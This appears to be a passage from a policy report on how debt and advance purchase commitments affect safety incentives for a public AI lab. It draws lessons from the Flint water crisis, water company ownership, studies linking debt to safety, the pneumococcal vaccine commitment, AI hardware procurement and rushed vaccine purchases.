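The official inquiries into the Flint water crisis mostly blame regulators and managers. The governor's task force found failures across the state government, from the environment and health departments to the emergency manager, according to a summary by AMWA, an association of large water utilities. Network for Public Health Law's *Learning from the Flint Water Crisis* (2020) agrees with the task force that the environmental regulator caused the crisis, because the regulator had the legal power to prevent it. Hakala (2016)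 reported that the task force also wanted the pipeline authority investigated. Hammer's *The Flint Water Crisis, KWA and Strategic-Structural Racism* goes further, arguing that racism led the authority, the state treasury, the regulator and the emergency managers to disregard the lives of Flint's residents.

No trial has settled who was responsible for the Flint water crisis. A judge acting as a one-person grand jury indicted nine officials on 42 charges, but Michigan's Supreme Court later rejected that procedure and the charges were dismissed. According to the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *AG Nessel Releases Flint Water Crisis Report* (2026), nobody named in the department's final report was convicted.

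Debt can help explain why Flint used the river, but not why nobody treated the water properly, which would have cost very little. A city with the same debts and a competent regulator could probably have used the river safely. The pipeline did not become Flint's main supply. The city now takes only 5% of its water from the county system that the pipeline feeds, and the rest from the successor to Detroit's system (EPA, 2025).

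A lab could make a similar mistake if it had committed to paying for a future system and needed something cheap to offer customers until that system was ready. It might use an old model in ways nobody had tested.

### Water companies with and without shareholders

England's water companies have shareholders and large debts. Welsh Water has debts but no shareholders, because a not-for-profit company bought it in 2001, mostly with borrowed money. If shareholders were the main reason for poor upkeep, Welsh Water ought to pollute noticeably less than the English companies.

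The Water Report gives the 2024 pollution figures for England, and Natural Resources Wales' *NRW strengthens regulation of water companies as annual performance reports published* gives those for Welsh Water. The rates in the table assume that the English companies serve 57 million people and Welsh Water 3.1 million.

| 2024 | England's nine sewerage companies | Welsh Water |
|---|---|---|
| All pollution incidents | 2,801 | 155 |
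| Incidents per million people | 49 | 50 |
| Serious incidents | 75 | 6 |
| Serious incidents per million people | 1.3 | 1.9 |

By this rough measure, the totals are almost the same, and Welsh Water does worse on serious incidents, though six is a small number. A count per mile of sewer would make the company look better because its network is long and rural. Welsh Water says its total was the second lowest in the industry (Water Briefing, 2025).

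Water companies in both England and Wales did badly in 2025. Only one English company earned the top rating of four stars, while Southern, Thames, South West and Yorkshire received one star each, according to Defra's *Environment Secretary commits to take further action against water bosses over pollution* (2026). Nation.Cymru's *Data shows mixed picture for water company environmental performance* (2026) reports a record number of serious pollution incidents in Wales. Shipton's *Welsh Water criticised for high incidence of serious pollution incidents* (2026) reports that the Welsh regulator attributed eight incidents with a significant impact to Welsh Water, plus one in another category. The company itself counted 11, six of them from one failing pipe that runs through a nature reserve.

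Neglected upkeep was part of the problem in Wales too. Ofwat, which regulates the companies' prices and service, found that Welsh Water had failed to operate, maintain and upgrade its sewage works properly. The company has to pay £44.7 million to put this right (Betteley, 2026, *Can Welsh Water finally stop 'unacceptable' sewage spills?*). In October 2026 a research group that includes a former Welsh economy minister concluded that the company's bond-based model was serving customers poorly (Shipton, 2026, *Welsh Water's business model 'is not working for Wales' says report*).

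Barry (2025), in *Performance of Welsh Water 'lagging behind' says watchdog*, reports that credit-rating agencies had downgraded Welsh Water, raising the cost of its bonds. Ofwat had put the company in its lowest performance group, with Thames, Southern, Yorkshire and SES Water. Welsh Water's revenue still rose by 27% to £583 million in the six months to September 2025, mainly because customers paid higher prices. The company has no shareholders to absorb the extra cost of borrowing, so that cost is likely to fall on customers or on the budget for repairs.

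The Independent Water Commission's *Final Report*, which made 88 recommendations in July 2025, could have compared forms of ownership more thoroughly. But the government had ruled out nationalisation before the Commission began, according to the BBC's *Five key takeaways from the landmark water sector review*. The Commission's chairman, Jon Cunliffe, also thought private companies could run water services if regulators supervised them well.

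Addleshaw Goddard's *What is the Cunliffe Report?*, a law firm's summary of the Commission's work, explains that a company that spent less than its maintenance allowance could count the difference as an efficiency saving, then spend the money on something else or pay it out as dividends. The private contractor in Hart and colleagues' model behaves the same way. Welsh Water can't pay dividends, but it can still spend the money on something else. The summary also says that Ofwat may have encouraged borrowing through the share of debt it assumes when it sets prices.

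The comparison therefore counts against the idea that a lab without investors will look after safety on its own. It is much weaker evidence about debt, because both kinds of company owe money, inherited old pipes and answer to the same price regulator. We can't tell from them how a water company without debt would behave. South West Water also received one star, although it has borrowed less for its size than Thames. Changes over time are also hard to interpret. Serious incidents in England rose by 60% in 2024, but the Environment Agency attributed this to more inspections rather than worse performance, according to *Rise in serious pollution incidents shows once again why rivers need regulators* (Duncan, 2025).

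*Reforming the water sector* (2026), by the Commons Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee, recommends faster intervention in failing companies and a credible threat of special administration, in which an administrator maintains the water supply while owners and lenders may lose money. Owners and lenders who believed the threat would have a reason to care about pollution before it bankrupted the company. The same threat might work for an AI lab if the administrator could keep a dangerous model switched off.

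### Statistical studies of money and safety

It is hard to tell from a handful of cases how each organisation would have fared with less debt, so larger samples help. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied airline accidents. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, studied injuries at work, and Chatterjee, Hass and Hribar (2023), in *Debt Covenant Violations and Employee Safety*, studied companies that had just broken the terms of a loan.

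| Study | Sample | Main comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rose | 35 large US airlines, 1957–86 | Accident rates after more and less profitable years | 7.4% fewer accidents when the profit margin was 7.6 points higher |
| Cohn and Wardlaw | 7,918 US workplaces, 2002–09 | The same workplace as its owner's debt changed | 5.6% more injuries in the year after debt rose by 22% of the owner's assets |
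| Chatterjee and colleagues | 2,049 US companies, 2000–17 | Companies on either side of a limit in their loan contract | 22% more safety violations and 83% higher penalties in the year after a breach |

Rose assumed that the number of accidents an airline could expect in a year was

D × e^(Xβ)

where D is the number of flights, X stands for the airline's circumstances and β for how much each of them matters. The estimate for the previous year's profit margin was −0.969. If the margin rises by 0.076, which is a typical variation, the accident rate falls by about 0.969 × 0.076, or 7.4%. For an average airline in the early 1980s that meant 3.17 accidents per million flights instead of 3.42. The estimate is imprecise enough that chance could just about explain it.

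The link between profit and safety could instead reflect bad management, which might cause both losses and accidents. Rose tested this by comparing each airline only with its own average, which removes lasting differences in management between airlines. The link became larger and more precisely estimated. The test can't rule out that management at some airlines got worse during the study period. The link was strongest among the smaller airlines, and Rose found no clear effect on accidents at the largest ones.

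Profit also differs from debt. Using data on less serious incidents, Rose added a measure of how easily airlines could pay their interest and found inconsistent results. Among small airlines, those that could more easily pay their interest reported more incidents. Cohn and Wardlaw cite a later study by Dionne and colleagues, who found some evidence that debt affected airline accidents, but only at companies that owed more than they owned, which is where the theory of risk shifting predicts trouble.

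In a newer study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007, Madsen, a researcher at Brigham Young University, found that accidents were most likely when an airline was close to its profit target. Each 10% deviation from the target, in either direction, was associated with a 7% lower chance of an accident, according to BYU. On this evidence, the most dangerous lab might be one that has almost reached a milestone rather than one that is desperately short of money.

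Cohn and Wardlaw come closer to measuring the effect of debt itself. Their full sample covered 25,380 workplaces owned by 2,251 companies, but the main estimate uses only the 7,918 workplaces that appeared more than once. By comparing each workplace with itself over time, they removed any lasting differences in how well workplaces were managed. They also found that injuries followed debt rather than preceding it, which makes it less likely that the cost of accidents had forced companies to borrow. The effect of debt on injuries is modest but larger than existing estimates of the effect of fines from safety inspectors.

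A new manager could still have increased both debt and injuries, so Cohn and Wardlaw looked for outside events that changed companies' finances. The most useful was the financial crisis, when companies with a lot of debt falling due in 2008 suddenly found it hard to replace, although they had chosen the dates years earlier. Cohn and Wardlaw compared them with similar companies that had less to repay. They also studied a 2004 tax break on foreign profits and the effect of oil prices on oil producers' other businesses. Across the three events, a typical increase in cash flow reduced injuries by between 8.4% and 11.9%. Bad management could explain this pattern only if it had coincided with all three. Cohn and Wardlaw do not treat their first estimate, from changes in debt, as strong evidence of cause by itself.

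Some evidence suggests that debt does not make companies less safe. Filer and Golbe found in 2003 that companies with more debt had fewer safety violations, though Cohn and Wardlaw point out that their sample was small. In later work with Nestoriak, Cohn and Wardlaw found that injury rates fell after private equity firms bought companies, even though such purchases usually add a lot of debt, possibly because the new owners were under less pressure to show good quarterly results. Cohn and Wardlaw's 2016 sample excludes regulated utilities, which would have been the best comparison for a public lab.

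Chatterjee and colleagues studied how safety changes when lenders gain power over a company. Many loan contracts contain covenants, promises to keep some measure of financial health above a fixed level. If a borrower falls even slightly below that level, the lender can demand early repayment, and usually uses this threat to negotiate. A company just below the line should have much the same managers and prospects as a company just above it, so a sudden difference in safety at the line is probably due to the breach. Safety violations increased after a breach only at companies that had no credit rating or were deeply in debt, and the increase was smaller where more workers belonged to unions.

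This is the best of the three designs for separating the effect of lenders from that of bad managers, but it has weaknesses. Chatterjee and colleagues counted official penalties, so they would miss dangers that no inspector found. A finance director can also adjust the accounts to stay just within the limit, and directors who fail to do so may be less competent in other ways. The result applies only to companies near the limit. For a public lab, it suggests that a bank loan with strict covenants could be more dangerous than a larger state-guaranteed bond with few conditions. The union result suggests that staff who can resist cuts provide some protection.

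### From neglected upkeep to early release

Most of the harm in these cases and studies came from skimping on upkeep or building something badly. Neglecting a pipe saves a water company money, but the main worry about an AI lab is early release, and ending tests early mostly saves time.

Part of a lab's work resembles upkeep. After releasing a model, the lab has to watch for misuse, repair security holes and update the filters that block dangerous requests. This work doesn't produce a new model, and customers may not notice for months if it gets worse. A lab struggling to pay its lenders would probably cut it, as companies cut maintenance and training, so the injury studies are fairly good evidence of how debt would affect this work.

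There is less evidence about opening something too soon. The warning about fuel loading at Sequoyah is the clearest example, and the Pacific railways show how payment for finished work can encourage haste. Cohn and Wardlaw also cite Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam, who found that companies with more debt were more likely to recall their products. A recall usually means that a company sold something before it had found a fault, which is close to what people fear from AI. Unlike a car maker, though, a lab can't recall a model once it has published the weights.

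The size of these effects would not carry over to an AI lab either. Injuries are common enough for managers to notice a rise and for researchers to count them, but a model might help someone start an epidemic without any earlier accidents as a warning. The victims would also have less influence over the lab. Workers can ask for higher pay for dangerous work, and Cohn and Wardlaw found that a company's value was 6.1% lower for each typical increase in its injury rate. Companies short of money let injuries rise despite that cost, and a lab would mostly escape it if its model hurt strangers.

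## Advance purchase commitments: how they work

Unlike a bond, an advance purchase commitment doesn't require the lab to pay interest. But the lab usually gets most of the money only once it delivers something that matches the buyer's description, so its incentive to work on safety depends heavily on whether that description covers safety.

### Four kinds of promise

Besides making an advance market commitment or an advance purchase agreement, a buyer can offer a prize for a result, which usually doesn't oblige the winner to supply anything afterwards. The buyer can also reserve capacity by paying for a share of what a factory or data centre will be able to produce.

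| | Who may win | What the buyer specifies | When the money moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance market commitment | Any supplier that meets the specification, sometimes several | The product's qualities, and often a maximum price | As a supplier delivers an eligible product |
| Advance purchase agreement | The supplier named in the contract | The product, the quantity and usually a delivery date | Often part on signing and the rest on delivery |
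| Prize | Whoever reaches the target first, or does best by a closing date | A result | After judges confirm the result |
| Capacity reservation | The owner of the factory or data centre | An amount of capacity and how long the buyer may use it | In advance or in instalments, even if the buyer leaves it idle |

Prizes for AI already exist. Velasco and colleagues describe a Brazilian challenge that pays research teams only after their algorithms reach a set accuracy in spotting illegal deforestation in satellite images.

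A supplier working towards a prize or a market commitment bears nearly all the cost of delay, because it has to fund its own work until it succeeds. A deposit under a purchase agreement moves some of that cost to the buyer, who may then press for early delivery, as governments did with vaccines during the Covid pandemic. The owner of a reserved data centre loses money if the building is late, but may lose nothing if an AI model is late.

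The sponsors of an advance market commitment can appoint an outside committee to judge safety. Buyers under a purchase agreement generally rely on a regulator, if there is one. Prize judges tend to check only the result, and a customer who has reserved computing capacity has little reason to ask about the models its supplier trains.

If the supplier fails under a market commitment or a prize, the buyer keeps its money and the supplier loses whatever it spent. Under the other two arrangements, the outcome depends on whether the contract requires the supplier to return what it has already received.

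### The pneumococcal vaccine commitment

The best-known advance market commitment paid for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis and was killing hundreds of thousands of young children a year, mostly in poor countries. It worked as follows:

1. In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion. Italy pledged $635 million and the United Kingdom $485 million. The legal agreements followed in 2009.
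2. The World Health Organization (WHO) drew up a target product profile, a list of the minimum qualities an eligible vaccine must have. The vaccine had to cover the strains behind at least 60% of serious pneumococcal disease in the region where it would be used, and be about as safe as the pneumococcal vaccine that rich countries already gave their children.
3. An independent committee judged whether each vaccine met the profile. The WHO also had to approve the vaccine for purchase by UN agencies.
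4. A manufacturer whose vaccine passed could sign a contract to supply a fixed number of doses a year for ten years, at no more than $3.50 each. This was the long-run price cap.
5. In return, the manufacturer received a share of the $1.5 billion as a top-up of $3.50 on each of its early doses, so it earned $7 for those.
6. Countries had to ask for the vaccine and pay a small part of the price. Gavi paid the rest of the $3.50 from its ordinary budget, some of which came from the vaccine bonds.

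Each manufacturer's share of the fund depended on how much vaccine it agreed to supply. Gavi expected to need 200 million doses a year, so a company that promised 30 million a year received 15% of the fund, or $225 million. That was enough for a top-up of $3.50 a dose on about 64 million of the 300 million doses the company would supply over ten years. If Gavi bought all 300 million at the price cap, the company would receive an average of $4.25 a dose. The contract guaranteed orders for less than half of one year's supply, so the manufacturer still carried much of the risk that countries would not want the vaccine.

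GSK and Pfizer each committed in 2010 to supply 30 million doses a year, and later agreed to supply more. Their prices had gradually fallen to about $3 a dose by 2020, when the Serum Institute of India became the third supplier at $2 a dose. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020) report in *Advance Market Commitments* that the programme had immunised more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. By 2018, nearly half of the children in the countries Gavi supports were getting the vaccine, a slightly higher share than in the rest of the world.

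It is much harder to say how many of those children would have been vaccinated without the commitment. Gavi might have bought the vaccine anyway, and there is no similar group of countries without the scheme to compare against. Kremer and colleagues instead compare the pneumococcal vaccine with the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought without a market commitment. Coverage in Gavi's countries caught up with the global rate almost five years sooner for the pneumococcal vaccine. This suggests that the commitment helped, but the two vaccines differed in other ways. For example, the WHO did not recommend rotavirus vaccination for every country until 2009, two years after its advice on pneumococcus. Kremer also helped to invent the market commitment, so he is not an independent judge of it.

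The commitment probably did little to get the first two vaccines invented. Pfizer's earlier version had been on sale in the United States since 2000. GSK's vaccine won European approval in March 2009, before the legal agreements were in place, and Pfizer's new one followed that December. Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity, complained that much of the subsidy went to two companies whose vaccines were already earning them large sums elsewhere. Kremer and colleagues argue that a commitment has to encourage research when a product is technologically distant, but mainly has to get companies to build enough factories when the product is close, as the pneumococcal vaccines were.

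The case is limited evidence about safety, because GSK and Pfizer had done most of their testing before the money was on offer and would not have risked their sales in rich countries by cutting trials short. The design does seem to work for slow suppliers, since the Serum Institute could still get a contract ten years after its rivals arrived, but a frontier AI lab that far behind would have nothing worth buying.

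### Writing safety into the specification

If a group of governments wanted to buy an AI model for their public services in the same way, they would publish a specification, cap the price of using the model, pay a top-up for early use and appoint a committee to decide which models qualify. The price cap and the top-up would need to cover much shorter periods than ten years, but neither is hard to imagine. The safety requirement in the specification would be the difficult part.

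Requiring a new vaccine to be about as safe as an existing one worked because the WHO could point to a vaccine with a known record. Manufacturers could then give the new vaccine to thousands of children and count the side effects, most of which appear within weeks. Every dose is also meant to be the same as the ones in the trial. A buyer of AI could ask for a model about as safe as those already on sale, but this would tie the standard to whatever competitors were willing to release. A more capable model may also be dangerous in new ways, and the worst failures may come from people trying to misuse it, who keep looking for ways around its safeguards after the tests have ended.

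Capability is much easier to specify than safety, because the buyer can set a benchmark score. If the specification otherwise requires only that the model be "safe", the lab will put its effort into the score, just as Holmstrom and Milgrom's builder concentrates on finishing on time when offered a bonus for it.

The buyer can still specify some of the safety work, such as filters that block a given share of dangerous requests, protection against theft of the model, and several months of access for outside testers. These requirements are worth having, but they would not reward a lab for discovering a danger that nobody had listed, and a lab that reported one might lose the contract.

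A supplier also has to spend its money years before it gets paid, and it will worry that the buyer will demand more once the money is spent. Economists call this hold-up, and a binding specification is meant to prevent it. With AI, though, a safety test written three years before delivery will probably be out of date. Letting the buyer rewrite the test makes the promise worth less to the lab, but a fixed test may force the buyer to pay for a model now known to be dangerous.

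A reasonable compromise would be for the contract to name the panel that must approve the model, but leave the test open. The panel would apply the standards of the day, and the buyer would pay a higher price to compensate the lab for the risk that those standards rise. The panel would have to be independent of the buyer as well as the lab, since a government that had changed its mind could otherwise get out of its promise by failing the model. The vaccine scheme could rely on the WHO and on drug regulators with decades of experience. Governments would have to build most of the equivalent for AI, and the panel's early judgements might not be very good.

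### Two specifications compared

An example with invented numbers shows how much a commitment's wording matters. A lab has a model that already meets the required capability score. It could deliver the model in June after brief tests, or in December after thorough ones. Its staff and computers cost $30 million a month. A group of governments has promised $600 million for the model, and interest rates are 5%.

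Under specification A, the governments pay if the model reaches the score by 30 June. Six more months of testing would cost the lab $180 million in running costs and the $600 million payment, a total of $780 million.

Under specification B, the governments pay once the model has reached the score and an independent panel has approved its safety, at any time in the next two years. If the lab waits until December, it loses the same $180 million, plus about $15 million in interest because the payment comes six months later. The total is $195 million, a quarter of the cost under A.

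Specification B can also give the lab a purely financial reason to spend more on safety. If an extra $20 million of safety research would bring approval forward by a month, the lab would save $32.5 million by funding it. Under A, the lab would earn nothing from the buyer for the same research.

But the lab might ask for approval in June anyway and hope that the panel misses the gaps in its tests. If a refusal carries no penalty, the lab has little reason not to try. Suppose that a lab whose model fails must wait a year before applying again. A refusal in June would then put it six months behind a lab that had waited until December, costing it another $195 million. Applying early would save $195 million if the panel approved the model and lose the same amount if it didn't, so it would be worthwhile only if the panel were more likely than not to approve the model by mistake. A weak panel would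 therefore give the lab a good reason to hurry even under specification B.

The lab also needs money to cover its expenses until December. Under B, it can't be sure whether or when the $600 million will arrive, so banks would lend it less against the promise. A new lab with no other income might therefore prefer A, despite the deadline.

### One winner or several

The number of suppliers who can win also affects the pressure to hurry. Suppose three equally good labs are competing, and the governments will give the whole $600 million to the first one that qualifies. Each lab's expected income is $200 million. If one lab spends six more months on testing and its chance of finishing first falls from one in three to one in ten, its expected income falls to $60 million, a loss of $140 million. Now suppose the governments instead reserve $200 million for each lab that qualifies within two years.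 The cautious lab would lose only six months' interest on its $200 million, about $5 million.

The vaccine fund was closer to the second arrangement. After GSK and Pfizer had signed their first contracts, $1.05 billion of the $1.5 billion remained for later ones. The donors had reason to split the money, since one company could not have made 200 million doses a year. An AI model is different because once one lab has built it, others can run as many copies as they like on their own computers. A government might still want a second supplier in case it lost access to the first, as Anthropic's foreign customers did in June 2026. But it would be paying twice for much the same thing, and finance ministries may not think a second supplier is worth the money.

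Sharing could have a cost for safety too, if the reserved money draws an extra lab into the race.

### Commitments for AI so far

No government appears to have made an advance market commitment for a frontier model. The closest case is the UK government's commitment to buy AI chips. Its *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026), published in June, set aside £150 million, up from £100 million, to buy new kinds of chips for running AI models after training. A further £250 million is to follow for other specialised hardware. The chips must beat the current state of the art, according to the government's *A decisive shift to power British AI*, which describes such commitments as binding and based on technical specifications agreed in advance.

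Three British companies, Fractile, OLIX and Lumai, share contracts worth £146.8 million, according to the UK government's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million* (2026). The government planned to choose the winners in the summer but announced them in December. Raconteur, a business magazine, had pointed out that much of the plan's budget could go to foreign firms. EconoTimes' *U.K. Awards £146.8 Million AI Hardware Contracts to Three Firms* (2026) notes that the government did not publish each company's share or a delivery timetable. It is also unclear whether the companies get any money before they deliver.

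Now that the contracts name their suppliers, the scheme looks more like three advance purchase agreements than an open market commitment. The UK government's *Expression of Interest* (2026) says the chips are for a £750 million public supercomputer whose first phase should open in early 2028. The machine will also have a core of ordinary hardware from established makers, so it would still have hardware if one chip were late, which should make it easier for the government to wait.

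The government also owns shares in two of the three companies, OLIX and Fractile, through its Sovereign AI fund. If either delivered a disappointing chip, the government would lower the value of its own investment by rejecting it. The sums are also modest for the companies. Fractile raised £165 million from investors in May 2026, more than the whole commitment, and those investors will probably have more influence over its schedule than the government.

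The British scheme offers little guidance on how to specify a model's safety, because the main requirement for a chip is performance, which engineers can measure. The chips may still help with safety, since Fractile's chief executive expects the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, to use them. A separate British scheme comes a little closer to buying models, though it is nearer to ordinary research procurement. Under it, Sovereign AI offers up to £100 million over the scheme's lifetime to companies that develop new AI capabilities for public bodies.

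Mistral has sold something more like a capacity reservation. In August 2026 it announced that five large organisations had agreed to buy computing from data centres it has mostly not built yet. The buyers are the chip-equipment maker ASML, the travel technology company Amadeus, the consultancy Capgemini, the shipping group CMA CGM and Caisse des Dépôts, a French state financial institution. The Next Web's *Five of Europe’s biggest companies just bought compute Mistral has not built* reports that they committed for about five years with no early exit, and can spend their credits across Mistral's computing services once the capacity opens. Mistral has not published the amounts, prices or delivery dates. Its first site has 44 megawatts of capacity, and the company wants about 200 by the end of 2027 and up to 1,000 by 2030.

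Mistral can show these promises to lenders and investors, much as the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative hoped to do with its licensing agreements. But the promises may not be strong evidence of demand. ASML led a €1.7 billion investment in Mistral in 2025, so it has its own reasons to help the company grow, and Caisse des Dépôts belongs to the French state.

The public terms put much more pressure on Mistral to finish its data centres than to release models. The customers have bought computing capacity, and Mistral will also offer them other developers' models, starting with one from the Chinese lab Z.ai. If Mistral held back one of its own models for six months of testing, it could presumably still deliver the promised capacity. A public lab that sold capacity in this way would have the same freedom to delay a model, but it could not use the sold capacity if it later wanted it for its own safety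 tests.

Tan and colleagues credit advance commitments from European governments with giving Airbus the stability to develop its first aircraft, and suggest that states do something similar for their Public AI Company. But by their own account, demand for AI is "harder, though not impossible" to pool, because it is spread across hundreds of millions of users and many businesses. In the 1960s, a few airlines and air forces bought most large aircraft, and many of them had close ties to the state, so governments could more easily guarantee sales. Tan and colleagues conclude that governments will have to rely on supplying computing, talent and models. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, criticises the EU's gigafactory plans for this emphasis on supply, arguing that demand will decide whether the money achieves anything.

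Both can be partly right, because a government that can't organise the whole market can still pool the purchases of its own hospitals, schools and ministries. The speed of AI development may be the bigger obstacle. Tan and colleagues contrast aircraft, which stay in production for decades, with AI models, which companies replace every few months. A government that promised in 2027 to buy a particular kind of model in 2030 could find on delivery that better ones were already cheap. It would probably protect itself by setting a firm delivery date or requiring the lab to match the best model then on sale, and either would make waiting more expensive for the lab.

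## Safety when governments buy vaccines in a hurry

Governments have several times promised to buy a vaccine before anyone knew whether it worked. These purchases are the closest thing to a test of how safety is affected when a buyer has committed its money and wants the product soon. The table compares five episodes, though the buyer in the first was a charity, and in the last the government bought factory space rather than vaccine.

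| Episode | Bought before approval | What released the money | Who judged safety | Who was liable | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polio, 1955 | $9 million of vaccine | Supply of vaccine, even if the trial failed | A federal laboratory, relying largely on the makers' tests | The makers | 164 cases of severe paralysis and 10 deaths from badly made batches |
| Swine flu, 1976 | Vaccine for most of the US population | Supply under federal contracts | Federal regulators, who tested every batch | The federal government, which could sue careless makers | About one extra case of Guillain–Barré syndrome per 100,000 people |
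| Pandemic flu, 2009 | Tens of millions of doses of Pandemrix | Supply, under contracts that came into force once there was a pandemic | The European medicines regulator | Mostly governments | One extra case of narcolepsy per 16,000 vaccinated young people in Finland |
| Operation Warp Speed, 2020 | 600 million doses of six Covid vaccines | Authorisation and delivery for Pfizer, milestones for the rest | The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Makers almost immune; a federal scheme pays for injuries | Rare allergic reactions, blood clots and heart inflammation |
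| Emergent, 2020–21 | $542 million of factory capacity | The passing of each month | The FDA and two customers | As for Warp Speed | No known injuries; 525 million wasted doses |

### Polio: a good trial and bad batches

In the early 1950s the US government paid for little of the work on polio. Roos, writing for History, says the campaign ran mostly on donations to the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis. The foundation supported Jonas Salk's research on a vaccine, which researchers tested in 1954 in a trial involving nearly 2 million children. Before the results were known, the foundation ordered $9 million worth of vaccine so that manufacturers would keep their production lines going, and it would have borne the loss if the trial had failed.

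On 12 April 1955, the day researchers announced that the trial had succeeded, regulators licensed five manufacturers. Medical Xpress (2014) describes the regulators as boosters more than sceptical observers. One of the five, Cutter Laboratories of California, then shipped vaccine that contained live virus. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* puts the number of contaminated doses at about 120,000. At least 220,000 people were exposed to the virus, including 100,000 who had only shared a home with a vaccinated child. Idaho normally had about 11 polio cases between April and June. That year it had 88, and the vaccine caused 84 of them. Cutter recalled its vaccine on 27 April, according to DocsTeach, a teaching site of the US National Archives.

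A longer trial would not have prevented this, because the children in the trial received vaccine that had been checked more thoroughly. The manufacturer, Salk's laboratory and the government each tested every batch used in 1954. After licensing, the government relied mostly on the manufacturers' own records. Cutter had thrown away several earlier batches because they still contained live virus, and the rules did not require it to report them. *The Cutter Incident* (Treanor, 2006), a review of a history by Paul Offit, adds that the manufacturers did not fully understand the process for killing the virus.

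The advance order probably played a small part. It gave Cutter no deadline, and the foundation's guarantee meant that a delay would have cost the manufacturers little. But because of the order, large stocks were ready on the day of the announcement, just before the summer polio season, and an official would have needed courage to hold them back for a few more weeks of checks.

An AI lab could make a similar mistake by testing one version of a model thoroughly and then releasing another, perhaps one compressed to run more cheaply.

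### Swine flu: the pause that nobody used

In early 1976 a new flu virus killed a soldier at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American. Congress provided $135 million, including $100 million for vaccine, according to GAO's *Answers to Questions Regarding Swine Flu Program* (1977). Four manufacturers were to make 200 million doses.

The manufacturers' insurers nearly stopped the 1976 US swine flu vaccination programme. Neustadt and Fineberg's *Liability* (1978), a chapter of a history commissioned by the US health department, describes how the insurers told officials in June that they would not cover the vaccine. They were less worried about the vaccine's dangers than about the legal cost of fighting the many baseless claims that 200 million injections would bring. The manufacturers responded by leaving their vaccine in vats instead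 of bottling it.

Congress gave way in August, after an outbreak of a mysterious disease among members of the American Legion had briefly looked like swine flu. The next chapter of the history, *Legislation*, explains that anyone injured by the vaccine would claim against the federal government, which could then sue a negligent manufacturer. The insurers still sold the manufacturers cover for negligence, and kept $8.5 million in premiums without having to pay out.

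Vaccinations began on 1 October. Officials stopped them in mid-December after finding a strong statistical link with Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, according to *Gaul v. United States* (1984). By January the government had counted more than 1,100 cases, half of them in vaccinated people, and 58 deaths, according to a book quoted in US Deadly Events' *1976*. The vaccine did not cause all of these, since the syndrome also occurs without it. The usual estimate is about one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or several hundred in all.

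The dispute over insurance had delayed the first injections by about three months. In July Ford asked the government's senior health official, Theodore Cooper, whether anything had changed since March. Cooper answered that a pandemic was still "possible" and its probability "unknown". That was accurate, but nobody had reported a new case anywhere for months and most specialists thought the danger was receding. The government could have finished making the vaccine and stored it until an outbreak, but it treated the delay as a problem to fix. The pandemic never came, so the people the vaccine harmed got no benefit from it.

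A government that has bought an AI model in advance can also pay for it without using it. This takes some pressure off the lab, but ministers would have to explain why they weren't using an expensive model.

### Pandemrix: buying a vaccine for an unknown virus

In the years before 2009, several European governments signed contracts for a pandemic flu vaccine before anyone knew which virus it would target. The orders would take effect if the WHO declared a pandemic, which it did in June 2009. GSK's vaccine, Pandemrix, received European approval that September.

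The regulator could act so quickly because it had done much of the work beforehand. GSK had tested a "mock-up" bird flu version in thousands of people and obtained a licence for it. The company then replaced the virus strain, as makers of ordinary flu vaccine do most years, and the regulator accepted the earlier safety data plus a small amount of new evidence.

In August 2010 doctors in Sweden and Finland reported that some vaccinated children had developed narcolepsy, a lifelong disorder that makes people fall asleep without warning. Nohynek and colleagues (2012) studied Finns aged 4 to 19 and found that narcolepsy was about 13 times as common among those who had received Pandemrix, or one extra case for every 16,000 vaccinated. In England, Miller and colleagues (2013) estimated one case for every 52,000 to 57,500 doses given to children and teenagers. Researchers have not settled how the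 vaccine caused the disorder. A very similar GSK vaccine used in Canada seems to have caused far fewer cases.

The advance contracts are hard to blame for a side effect that nobody had foreseen, but they may have had more influence on a later decision. In January 2011, when Britain ran short of seasonal flu vaccine, the government let doctors use its leftover Pandemrix, five months after the first reports of narcolepsy. The regulator had not yet confirmed the link, and flu patients were filling intensive care beds. Still, the government would have been less likely to choose this vaccine if it had not already owned millions of doses.

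### What a longer trial could have found

Suppose that a vaccine injures a fraction p of the people who receive it. The chance that a trial with n vaccinated volunteers includes at least one injury is

1 − (1 − p)^n, or approximately 1 − e^(−np)

For this chance to reach 95%, np must be about 3, so the trial needs about 3/p vaccinated volunteers. The table applies the formula to a trial with 20,000 vaccinated volunteers, roughly as many as Pfizer's Covid trial had.

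| Side effect | Approximate rate | Chance of at least one case among 20,000 | Volunteers needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narcolepsy, Finland (ages 4–19) | 1 in 16,000 | 71% | 48,000 |
| Narcolepsy, England (children and teenagers) | 1 in 55,000 | 30% | 165,000 |
| Severe allergic reaction, Pfizer's Covid vaccine | 1 in 90,000 | 20% | 270,000 |
| Guillain–Barré syndrome, 1976 | 1 in 100,000 | 18% | 300,000 |
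| Blood clots, Janssen's Covid vaccine | 1 in 1.1 million | 2% | 3.4 million |

The clot rate is based on the six cases that American officials knew of when they recommended a pause in April 2021, after about 6.8 million doses. They later found more. Because a single case would not have proved anything, a convincing trial would have to be several times larger than the last column suggests.

A longer trial would not have solved this problem, because watching the same 20,000 people for six months instead of two adds no volunteers. The extra time would have helped most with narcolepsy, which doctors may take many months to diagnose. Larger trials are possible when regulators know which side effect to look for. After a rotavirus vaccine caused bowel blockages in the late 1990s, the makers of the next two rotavirus vaccines each tested theirs on more than 60,000 infants. But nobody running a flu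 vaccine trial in 2009 had a reason to look for narcolepsy.

The polio disaster was different, because better checks on each batch could have prevented it. Buying in a hurry is dangerous mainly when it weakens such checks. A government that took more time would probably have missed the rare side effects too.

### How Operation Warp Speed saved time

Operation Warp Speed, the US programme for Covid vaccines, is the strongest evidence that a government can buy in a hurry without giving up on safety. The first American outside a trial received a vaccine in December 2020, about a year after researchers had begun work. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) explains where the time came from:

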